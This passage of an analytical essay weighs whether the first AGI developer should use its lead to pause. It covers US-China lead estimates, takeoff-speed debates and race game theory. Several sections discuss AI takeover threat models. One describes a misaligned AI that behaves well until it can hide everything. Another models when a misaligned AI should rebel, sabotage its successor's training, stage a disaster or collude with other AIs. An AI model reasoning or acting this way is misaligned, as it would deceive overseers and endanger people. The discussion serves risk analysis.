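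Plan B is the closest of the four to a pivotal act, and it raises the same problem of how others will react. Marsh sees four ways it could end. The United States could use a decisive strategic advantage to impose its will on everyone else. The United States could hand control to superhuman AIs that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal later, with many more chips to account for and less trust between them. Marsh thinks Plan A carries about half the existential risk of Plan B, and that Plans C and D are riskier than Plan B because at least one lab would very probably rush ahead if no government stopped it.

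### How long the leads are

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader's models first reached the score of the follower's best current model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index for this purpose. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have been closer to the best closed models in 2026, with an average lag of four months since January, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models trailed by six to ten months in early 2025 and have since cut that to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

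Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails the frontier can differ widely, even for a single model. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, and more likely six.

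Whether Kimi K3 has caught up with the US frontier depends partly on the test. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Hacking tests are more relevant to the first-mover problem, since a lead in dangerous abilities matters more than a lead in answering customers' questions.

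The gap between American and Chinese models looks tiny as a percentage, but a small percentage can represent months of work. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models is eight points, which is only about 5% of GPT-5.2 Pro's score of roughly 152 but corresponds to a lag of four months.

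Since the summer, estimates of how far China trails the United States have stayed at several months. In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on Chinese labs. Months may also be a misleading unit while progress is speeding up. thezvi points out that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now". Six months at the 2026 pace may bring more progress than eight months did a year or two before.

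The gaps between the top American labs are much shorter. According to scaling01's dates, GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days after Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 followed a week later. Release dates are only a rough guide, because models released a month apart may not be equally good and every lab has newer models it hasn't released. Still, these dates don't suggest that any one company has a six-month lead.

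### What a year might buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, even though it is now only four to eight months behind. Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods, so they would slow down once there were no new ones to copy. If the current gap is six months, the estimate implies that China would advance at about half its present speed on its own. By this estimate, a leader that paused to work on safety would have more time than the current gap suggests.

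The project gives a worked example of what the time could achieve. At full speed, the takeoff from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task lasts 18 months, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period is 75%. In the regulated version, the government requires companies to keep their risk below a limit and to show this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that what they are doing is safe enough. Independent assessors with the same access as employees check the arguments. The chance of takeover falls to about 40%, and the United States stays ahead of China.

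With three frontier companies, the project says, 40% works out at roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies running for 18 months make 54 company-months, and if each month carries the same risk *h*, then

1 − (1 − h)^54 = 0.40

which gives h ≈ 0.94%. The same sum for a 75% risk gives about 2.5% a month. So in this example the safety rules have to cut the monthly risk by more than half. If they also stretched the takeoff by a year, there would be 90 company-months, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Slowing down exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, so it helps only if the risk in each month falls by more than enough to make up for the extra months.

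The figures of 75% and 40% are judgments, since nobody has the data to calculate them. The project chose them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also does not present 1% a month as safe, and compares that figure with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

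The example also assumes that the extra time helps a great deal. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks tests could miss an AI that hides its misalignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says developers may also need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures may also slow training by taking up computing power. He expects the work to take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough if humans did all of it.

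Supporters of burning the lead reply that a great many AIs could help with the work. AIs that think a hundred times faster than a person would get through 50 years of thought in a six-month pause. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion such researchers could solve alignment in a few years if they were honest and on the developers' side. A developer with only months would need them to finish sooner, and it would have to trust their work before it had solved how to make AIs trustworthy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A developer would therefore have to come up with a plan during the pause as well as carry it out.

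### Theft and copying

A follower can close the gap by stealing the leader's model instead of doing the research itself. If it copies the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, and has enough computers, it can run the model straight away. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China could get superhuman AI right after they build it. Using the lead for safety work increases the risk of theft in one respect, because a developer that pauses when its models are close to dangerous keeps its most dangerous model on its servers for months.

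The project proposes slowing capability work while improving security as fast as possible. A company that did this might have a bigger lead at the superhuman level than one that raced there and had its models stolen. Amodei would make strong protection of model weights a legal duty. Marsh agrees that data centres able to resist a foreign state would greatly reduce theft, but isn't sure they would be good overall. They would make it easier to carry out an intelligence explosion in secret. A company that expects rivals to steal its models also has less reason to push ahead, so better security might speed up the race.

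Followers can also copy a model without breaking in, through distillation. A developer can collect a stronger model's answers as an ordinary customer and train its own model on them. thezvi considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft after its release. A distilled model may be less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use, which would fit its weak results in the government hacking tests.

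Distillation shortens a lead only while the leader keeps selling its best models. If a developer paused and released nothing stronger, distillation would give its followers only the answers of older models to learn from. This is part of why the AI Futures Project expects China to need a whole year to catch up. But the leader would give up the income from its newest models, and it may need that income to pay for the computers that do the safety work.

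Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing China. Amodei credits them with a major part in America's advantage and wants to tighten them. Marsh is less certain, since they encourage smuggling and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Both would make a later agreement harder to verify. Marsh sees a better case for controls on chipmaking machines, which would hold back China's chip industry directly, though they too might speed it up in the long run.

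### The lab next door

America's lead in AI means the lead of its best company over China's best. No single company can use that whole lead to slow down, because its American competitors would catch up first. If Anthropic had stopped after releasing Fable 5, OpenAI would have had a comparable model on sale within 30 days, so Anthropic could have paused for at most 30 days before losing its lead. A company could try to outgrow its competitors first, as in Marsh's version of Plan C, where the leading firm gathers as much computing power as it can in order to slow down later, but its competitors would find this hard to distinguish from racing.

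The AI Futures Project's proposals avoid the problem by binding every American developer at once. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Because companies would have to publish the safety work, they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research. Another proposal would let companies use AI in their research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The project assumes that the federal government would enforce such rules, though it thinks state governments or an agreement between the companies might be enough for some of them.

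In the worked example, the fall from 75% to 40% comes from rules that apply to all three frontier companies, so it isn't an estimate of what one careful company could achieve while the other two raced. But a careful company can help bring the rules about. Amodei points out that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about their safety practices, and in June it published its own proposal for mandatory testing. A company has more credibility when it asks for rules that would restrict its own best models. It could ask for the same rules from third place, however, so this is more an argument for having a careful company near the frontier than for having one get there first.

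### Knowing the lead and spending it

A developer that plans to use up its lead by pausing has to know how long the lead is. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts hadn't expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027, about six months after it actually arrived. If a company had planned a six-month pause based on that forecast, its rival could have caught up almost as soon as the pause began. But if the more cautious assessments of Kimi K3 are right, the same company might have panicked in July and canceled a pause it still had time for. Unreleased models add to the uncertainty on both sides.

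Better measurement would help, and the AI Futures Project wants the government to build up its own ability to test frontier models, including those companies keep for internal use. That would show how the American labs compare with one another, but Chinese labs would have no duty to take part. The danger threshold is just as hard to identify. The project warns that by the time everybody agrees that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Some of its members would therefore start slowing down aggressively now, and all of them would start with a moderate trial to learn how to slow down.

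A developer might also know how far ahead it is and still choose not to pause. A pause costs money, every company can believe that it is the careful one and should stay in front, and some companies' safety policies let them relax their standards if rivals don't match them. Governments face a similar temptation. Fortune suggested that the arrival of Kimi K3 could lead Washington to loosen its controls on American developers so that they stayed ahead. News that the lead had shrunk would then shorten the pause just when the followers had become more dangerous.

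Supporters of the plan would take the decision away from the people under pressure. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei thinks the industry should go further, because he worries that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted fully with AI. Under the AI Futures Project's safety-case rules, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk. The project admits that companies would press the assessors to find them safe, and that a hostile government could use these subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed limit on computing power is harder to abuse, but it would apply equally in dangerous and harmless months.

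Even a developer with good information and firm rules would be working to a timetable set by its rivals. The AI Futures Project reassures critics of a pause that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. In that case the pause would end when China came close, whether or not the safety work was finished. The project hopes that by then China would have adopted similar rules of its own or become willing to make a deal.

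## The case that no single first system will matter so much

The plans for using a lead assume that the first AGI will be very different from the systems built just before and after it. If AGI arrives gradually, and several developers have comparable systems at every stage, no single system has to end the danger or can easily take over. People who expect this disagree about much else. Hanson pictures an economy full of competing machines. Paul Christiano expects an upheaval within a few years that might still kill everyone, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades.

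### Hanson against the brain in a basement

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog exchange and their 2011 live debate. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never came close to the dominance imagined for UberTool. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools depend on thousands of small improvements that a large community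 makes over time.

Hanson thought the same would hold for AI. He estimated that an AI would have to grow more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability to get from insignificance to world domination. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its power would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, which is only six orders of magnitude. One project would need far more insights, or far bigger ones, before anybody copied its work. Yudkowsky replied that the growth could come in stages. An AI might take years to reach a critical point, gain two to six orders of magnitude on the way to nanotechnology, and grow further after that. Even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that people who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it, but Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

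Hanson also compared AI with earlier jumps in economic growth. The first humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. Hanson estimated that farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying them and intermarrying with them. The pioneers of industry gained less still, since they needed suppliers and customers elsewhere. Hanson thought the advantage shrank because ideas leaked more easily each time. Yudkowsky thought AI projects were more like species than trading nations, because each wrote its own code and two AIs with different designs couldn't exchange what they had learned. Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which is good in thousands of small ways, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a function that somebody has to build first. The audience at their 2011 debate favoured Yudkowsky 45–40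 beforehand and Hanson 33–32 afterwards, though Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

Both men have since been wrong about something important. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", but a huge industry built today's AI, and trailing companies copy the leaders' methods and even train on their models' answers. This is the leakage Hanson described. But Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, and as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes, machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have made great progress by roughly that route, although their raw data is mostly human writing, the shared content that Hanson said any AI would have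 to inherit.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds a better one. The slightly worse version would be almost as useful to an economy and almost as dangerous in a war. The developer of the better one would therefore face rivals who already had something nearly as good, in a world that was already changing fast.

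Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be the fastest boom in history. His test is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden gaps. In the model it describes, AIs go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AIs follow within another year. Christiano gives a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

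In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether the slightly worse version would matter. Yudkowsky accepted that it would exist, but he pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that very nearly could, and it changed nothing. He added that chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have and don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still came across a small change that opened up many skills at once, so such changes must exist and AI developers could come across one too. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, partly because regulation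 would keep weaker AIs from having much effect.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even the boom will come so quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) describes a future in which people and organisations keep control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's work. They present this as the median outcome and try to make predictions that could be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. On catastrophic risk, the slides for a talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, say "We have work to do but we're on track."

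Their main answer to that risk is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Better hospital security, for instance, helps against attackers whichever AI they use. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse. They returned to this in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far. The critic feared that AI would quickly become dangerous in many new areas, and wanted governments to be able to restrict what companies release.

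Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, summarises its objections to extraordinary measures: they respond to harms that people only anticipate, limit the freedom of those who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The essay also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance weakens the case considerably, because resilience is the alternative to extraordinary measures.

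*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down defenders is especially unwise if attackers are speeding up.

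Slow adoption offers only limited reassurance about the first-mover problem. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but a dangerous AI could do harm from a single copy in its developer's data centre. A defender of the normal-technology view can answer that a system with little access to the world has little power over it. That answer depends heavily on the developer's ability to limit the system's access.

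### Practice, rivals and defences

A gradual arrival could reduce the danger by letting developers practise on weaker systems, which fail first, do less harm, and reveal what needs fixing. Christiano makes this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. Before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. Developers can also keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, Christiano expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too, and people can usually check a solution more easily than they can find one. He admits that this doesn't guarantee that the AIs will solve a problem that people couldn't.

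Another protection is that a system trying to take over would have to defeat the other AIs as well as people. How well they could resist depends on how quickly a lead in time becomes a lead in ability. If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every T months, then

Leader's advantage = 2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every six months, a system with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival, and three such rivals might contain it together. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and no likely coalition could contain it. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable. Training a new frontier model currently takes months, which makes the twofold advantage more plausible, at least while AIs can improve only by training successors. An AI that could rewrite its own software as it ran might improve much faster.

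The formula also assumes that rivals can add their abilities together. Yudkowsky denied this in 2008, noting that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. But the rivals would have computers, money and legal authority of their own, and they wouldn't have to match the leader's best idea to cut off its electricity.

Even if AIs keep one another in check, they may not protect people. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that they won't collectively race ahead of humans. If they had no concern for people, they could agree to shut them out, since people would be slow and defenceless. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. He wanted developers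 to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. Insurers would then have a reason to require tests. Developers who feared that one of them would win everything could also exchange shares in advance.

Gradual progress would also give people time to improve their defences. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even a short lead over China gives the American government and companies time to strengthen the country's defences. A software company could use the newest model to find and fix flaws before less careful developers had a model as good. Christiano adds that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If well-run AIs had already secured the vulnerable computers and taken the easy profits, a rogue system would have less to seize, and no single pivotal act would be necessary.

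This does bring back a modest first-mover advantage, since defenders need strong models before attackers have them. Strong defences are also a problem for anyone who still hopes for a pivotal act. Defences that keep a misaligned AI out of a data centre also prevent an aligned AI from shutting it down, even if a reckless company inside is about to build something lethal.

### The point where failure becomes permanent

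Yudkowsky replies that even gradual progress includes a first critical try. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on that try, but he says Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to a different one, that nothing learned from earlier experiments and failures will help. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in AIs that aren't good at it. *AGI Ruin* warns that deception could hide later problems, but Christiano thinks this hardly changes the overall odds, because developers who fail to solve deception lose anyway, and those who solve it can then study the problems it hid.

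The value of this practice depends on how much of it carries over to the stronger system. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first system past the critical point would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if developers had learned nothing, and that each near miss lets them remove a third of the remaining risk. Six near misses would cut the risk to about 4%. But if half of the original risk comes from faults that no weaker system has, six near misses would leave a risk of about 27%. Another six would cut it only to about 25%, so more practice of the same kind would achieve almost nothing.

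Christiano's side therefore has to assume that near misses and fatal failures mostly have the same causes, and that each new system is similar enough to the last for the repairs to keep working. Yudkowsky's side has to assume that something important changes close to the critical point. In his best example, an AI that expects to hide only 95% of what it is doing behaves well because it doesn't want to be caught, but misbehaves once it is certain it can hide everything. A slight improvement in its ability to hide changes its behaviour completely, and tests on the earlier version would have found only good behaviour.

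Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training should weed out any AI that holds back its abilities. This is a good reason to think developers will know roughly what their systems can do, but a weaker reason to think they will know their systems' goals, since an AI could do excellent work while waiting for an opportunity to act against its developers.

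Christiano is also pessimistic about whether developers will use what they could learn. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, though not so much the scientific one. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual until an AI can do research on its own, and then jump to superintelligence. Plans to have such an AI build defences require its developers to stop there, just when going further has become easiest.

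### When the first system can't afford to wait

Waiting to act is risky for a misaligned AI in a world of many AIs. Accounts of such an AI often have it behave well for years and strike once it is sure of winning, but its developers may replace it within months with a version that has slightly different goals. Other companies' AIs may also have goals incompatible with its own. If it waits too long, one of those AIs may get control first.

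A simple model shows how this could change its decision. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overcoming human resistance today, and that chance doubles every year. Suppose also that it must then beat every other AI, and that each AI, including itself, is equally likely to win. Its overall chance of success is its chance of overcoming human resistance divided by the number of AIs. If there is one AI now and the number grows by 50% a year, the AI does better by waiting. After three years its overall chance is 8% divided by 3.4, or about 2.4%. This peaks at about 7% after about six and a half years, when the AI is certain to overcome human resistance. But if the number of AIs triples every year, its overall chance falls to 0.7% after one year and keeps falling, so it should act immediately, even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

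By this reasoning, the AIs with the poorest prospects are the quickest to rebel. That would be fairly good for people, because a weak AI's attempt would probably fail and would let everybody see that the danger was real. AIs might also report one another, since exposing a rival would remove a competitor and earn human trust.

The same pressure could lead to something worse than a clumsy escape. An attempt with a 1% chance of taking over the world could still kill millions of people if it involved an engineered disease. An AI trying to gain time might stage a medium-sized disaster and let a competitor take the blame, so that governments slowed everyone else down. It might secretly sabotage its successor's training, which would give people no warning. Several AIs might also pool their knowledge and agree to wait, although each would have reason to betray the others first.

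Yudkowsky's argument about concealment supports the opposite conclusion, since an AI that expects to be caught has good reason to do nothing. Which argument applies depends on what the AI expects to happen if it stays quiet. If it expects to be replaced in three months and cares only about a goal its successor won't share, a small chance of achieving that goal is better than none. If its successor will want much the same things, it can leave the attempt to the successor. An AI with modest wants might do better to bargain with its developers than to fight them. The model leaves out bargaining because it assumes only one AI can get what it wants.

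A failed attempt would help only if people responded well. Yudkowsky thinks the developers might back off, try and fail to align the system, and then watch somebody else go ahead. He points to Covid, when rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Christiano largely agrees on this point. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and the pandemic made him less confident.

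### What each side makes of 2025 and 2026

Gradualists can point out that the leading developers stayed close together in 2026, and no system broke away from the rest. The agents that got loose that summer were also the sort of early, survivable failure that Christiano predicted.

Yudkowsky's side can also cite these incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could go unreported. Its other examples are the RubyGems incident in May and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June, which came to light only later. At most one company can learn from a near miss that stays secret. The economy also looks closer to what Yudkowsky expected, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years despite what AI can now do. Christiano can reply that the boom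 is still to come, because his prediction was about the period leading up to much stronger AI.

The close race is weaker evidence than it looks, because even someone who expects one AI to pull far ahead would expect a close race until AIs could improve themselves quickly. How the gap changes as AI takes over more of the labs' research would be more informative. Yudkowsky's view becomes more likely if a six-month lead starts to give a much larger advantage in ability and followers can no longer copy what the leader does. Hanson's and Christiano's view becomes more likely if the followers automate their own research at about the same time and the advantage stays small.

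Christiano's growth test would settle the matter, but if Yudkowsky is right, everyone would be dead before the result was known. Developers could test much sooner how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. Before training each new model, a company could publish which known faults it expected to find, how often, and which safeguards should still work. Accurate forecasts over several generations would support Christiano, especially across a large jump in ability, while a serious fault that no weaker model had shown would support Yudkowsky. But even a perfect record would come from systems too weak to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky could accept every result and still expect the next system to be different.

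## The case that nobody should race to be first

If one system could decide the future, a country might conclude that it has to build that system first. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to win the race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reasons for such a programme has even better reasons not to start it.

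### Why the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman ask what a race to build superintelligence would be like if two beliefs held by people who want to race were true. They don't defend either belief. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. The advantage would be decisive only if capability rose so fast that rivals had no time to catch up or interfere, and only if the new system could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

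A rival that held the same beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer deter the United States. Hacking the data centres, or bombing them with conventional weapons, might look less dangerous than waiting. In one war game about such a race, the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the project's work has a stronger reason to attack.

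The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and staff it needed would probably reveal it. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the Americans had no time to spare for safety.

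Suppose the United States wins the race without a war. It would then have a machine that can defeat any army, so losing control of it would threaten the country's survival as much as losing the race to China. Loss of control would also be more likely than if progress were slow, because the sudden leap that produces a decisive advantage leaves little time to adapt safety methods to the stronger system.

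If the machine does obey, the few people who give it orders would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well. They might be one company's managers, a project leader or part of the security services. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse illegal orders, so a machine that took their place would need principles that its operators couldn't override. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project built quickly and in secret would leave time for the public to debate those principles. The risk of a coup undermines the usual reason for beating China, which is to protect democracy.

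The argument holds even if alignment is fairly easy, because the dangers of war and of a coup remain. But it addresses governments that race out of fear. A government that wanted to dominate the others might accept the danger of war to do so.

### The ways a race could go wrong

Besides the dangers of war and of losing control to AI, Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could start a race and lose it. They also describe routes to war other than a deliberate attack on a rival's project. As AI speeds up warfare, a weaker country might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Countries can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Taiwan also supplies much of the world's advanced chips, and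 the United States and China might fight over the island anyway.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack to stop a rival's project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States has risked nuclear war over a rival's weapons before, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. If this is right, the danger of attack is low while few governments believe in superintelligence and rises as more of them do. A government that publicly stakes its future on winning the race would then help to create the danger.

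They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the Americans finished, and that Washington would then treat safety as an important goal. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI, but they think it has shown little concern for alignment.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American sources "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the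 government does and benefit from a policy of competition. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, and Chinese companies can compete hard for customers without any national plan for superintelligence. Still, if China isn't racing, the United States has less to fear from holding back, and an American race could provoke China into starting its own.

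The Trump administration and other critics of regulation warn that the United States would fall behind its competitors. In effect, they are arguing that China wouldn't stop if the United States did. That is a reason to doubt that restraint would be mutual, not an argument that racing is safe. A country can agree that all the dangers are real and still race if it expects its rival to.

### How much trust restraint needs

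In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, but it would stop if inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

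They call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair, but swaps the 0 and the 2 to match their description. Their own table would make restraint the best choice even against a rival that raced.

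| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10p by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

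The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who stopped. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage might score that outcome at −100 rather than 0, in which case restraint makes sense only if p is above 93%. If a race between the two is nearly as disastrous, say −90 for each, the threshold falls to 56%. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think a race would be disastrous, but their assumptions make being left behind disastrous too, so verification would have to be better than the 11% figure suggests.

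They think it could be, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would stand out from ordinary civilian AI, though they concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike, and so mixed together, that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different, for example with special hardware. That might help with weapons, but frontier AI systems are commercial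 products, and a dangerous one might look no different from the last model a company sold.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that with a serious effort, countries could be able to check within a few years whether data centres follow AI rules. The countries would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where checks could run without exposing secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that under MIRI's draft agreement to stop altogether, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They still recommend the agreement because they think racing is worse.

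### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for slowing down without stopping is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this delay but doesn't predict it will happen. Thomas Larsen, its lead author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", and that the change should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

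hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events. The countries declare their computing power and pause all new training, while people keep using existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule of total research transparency. Companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Customers' conversations stay private.

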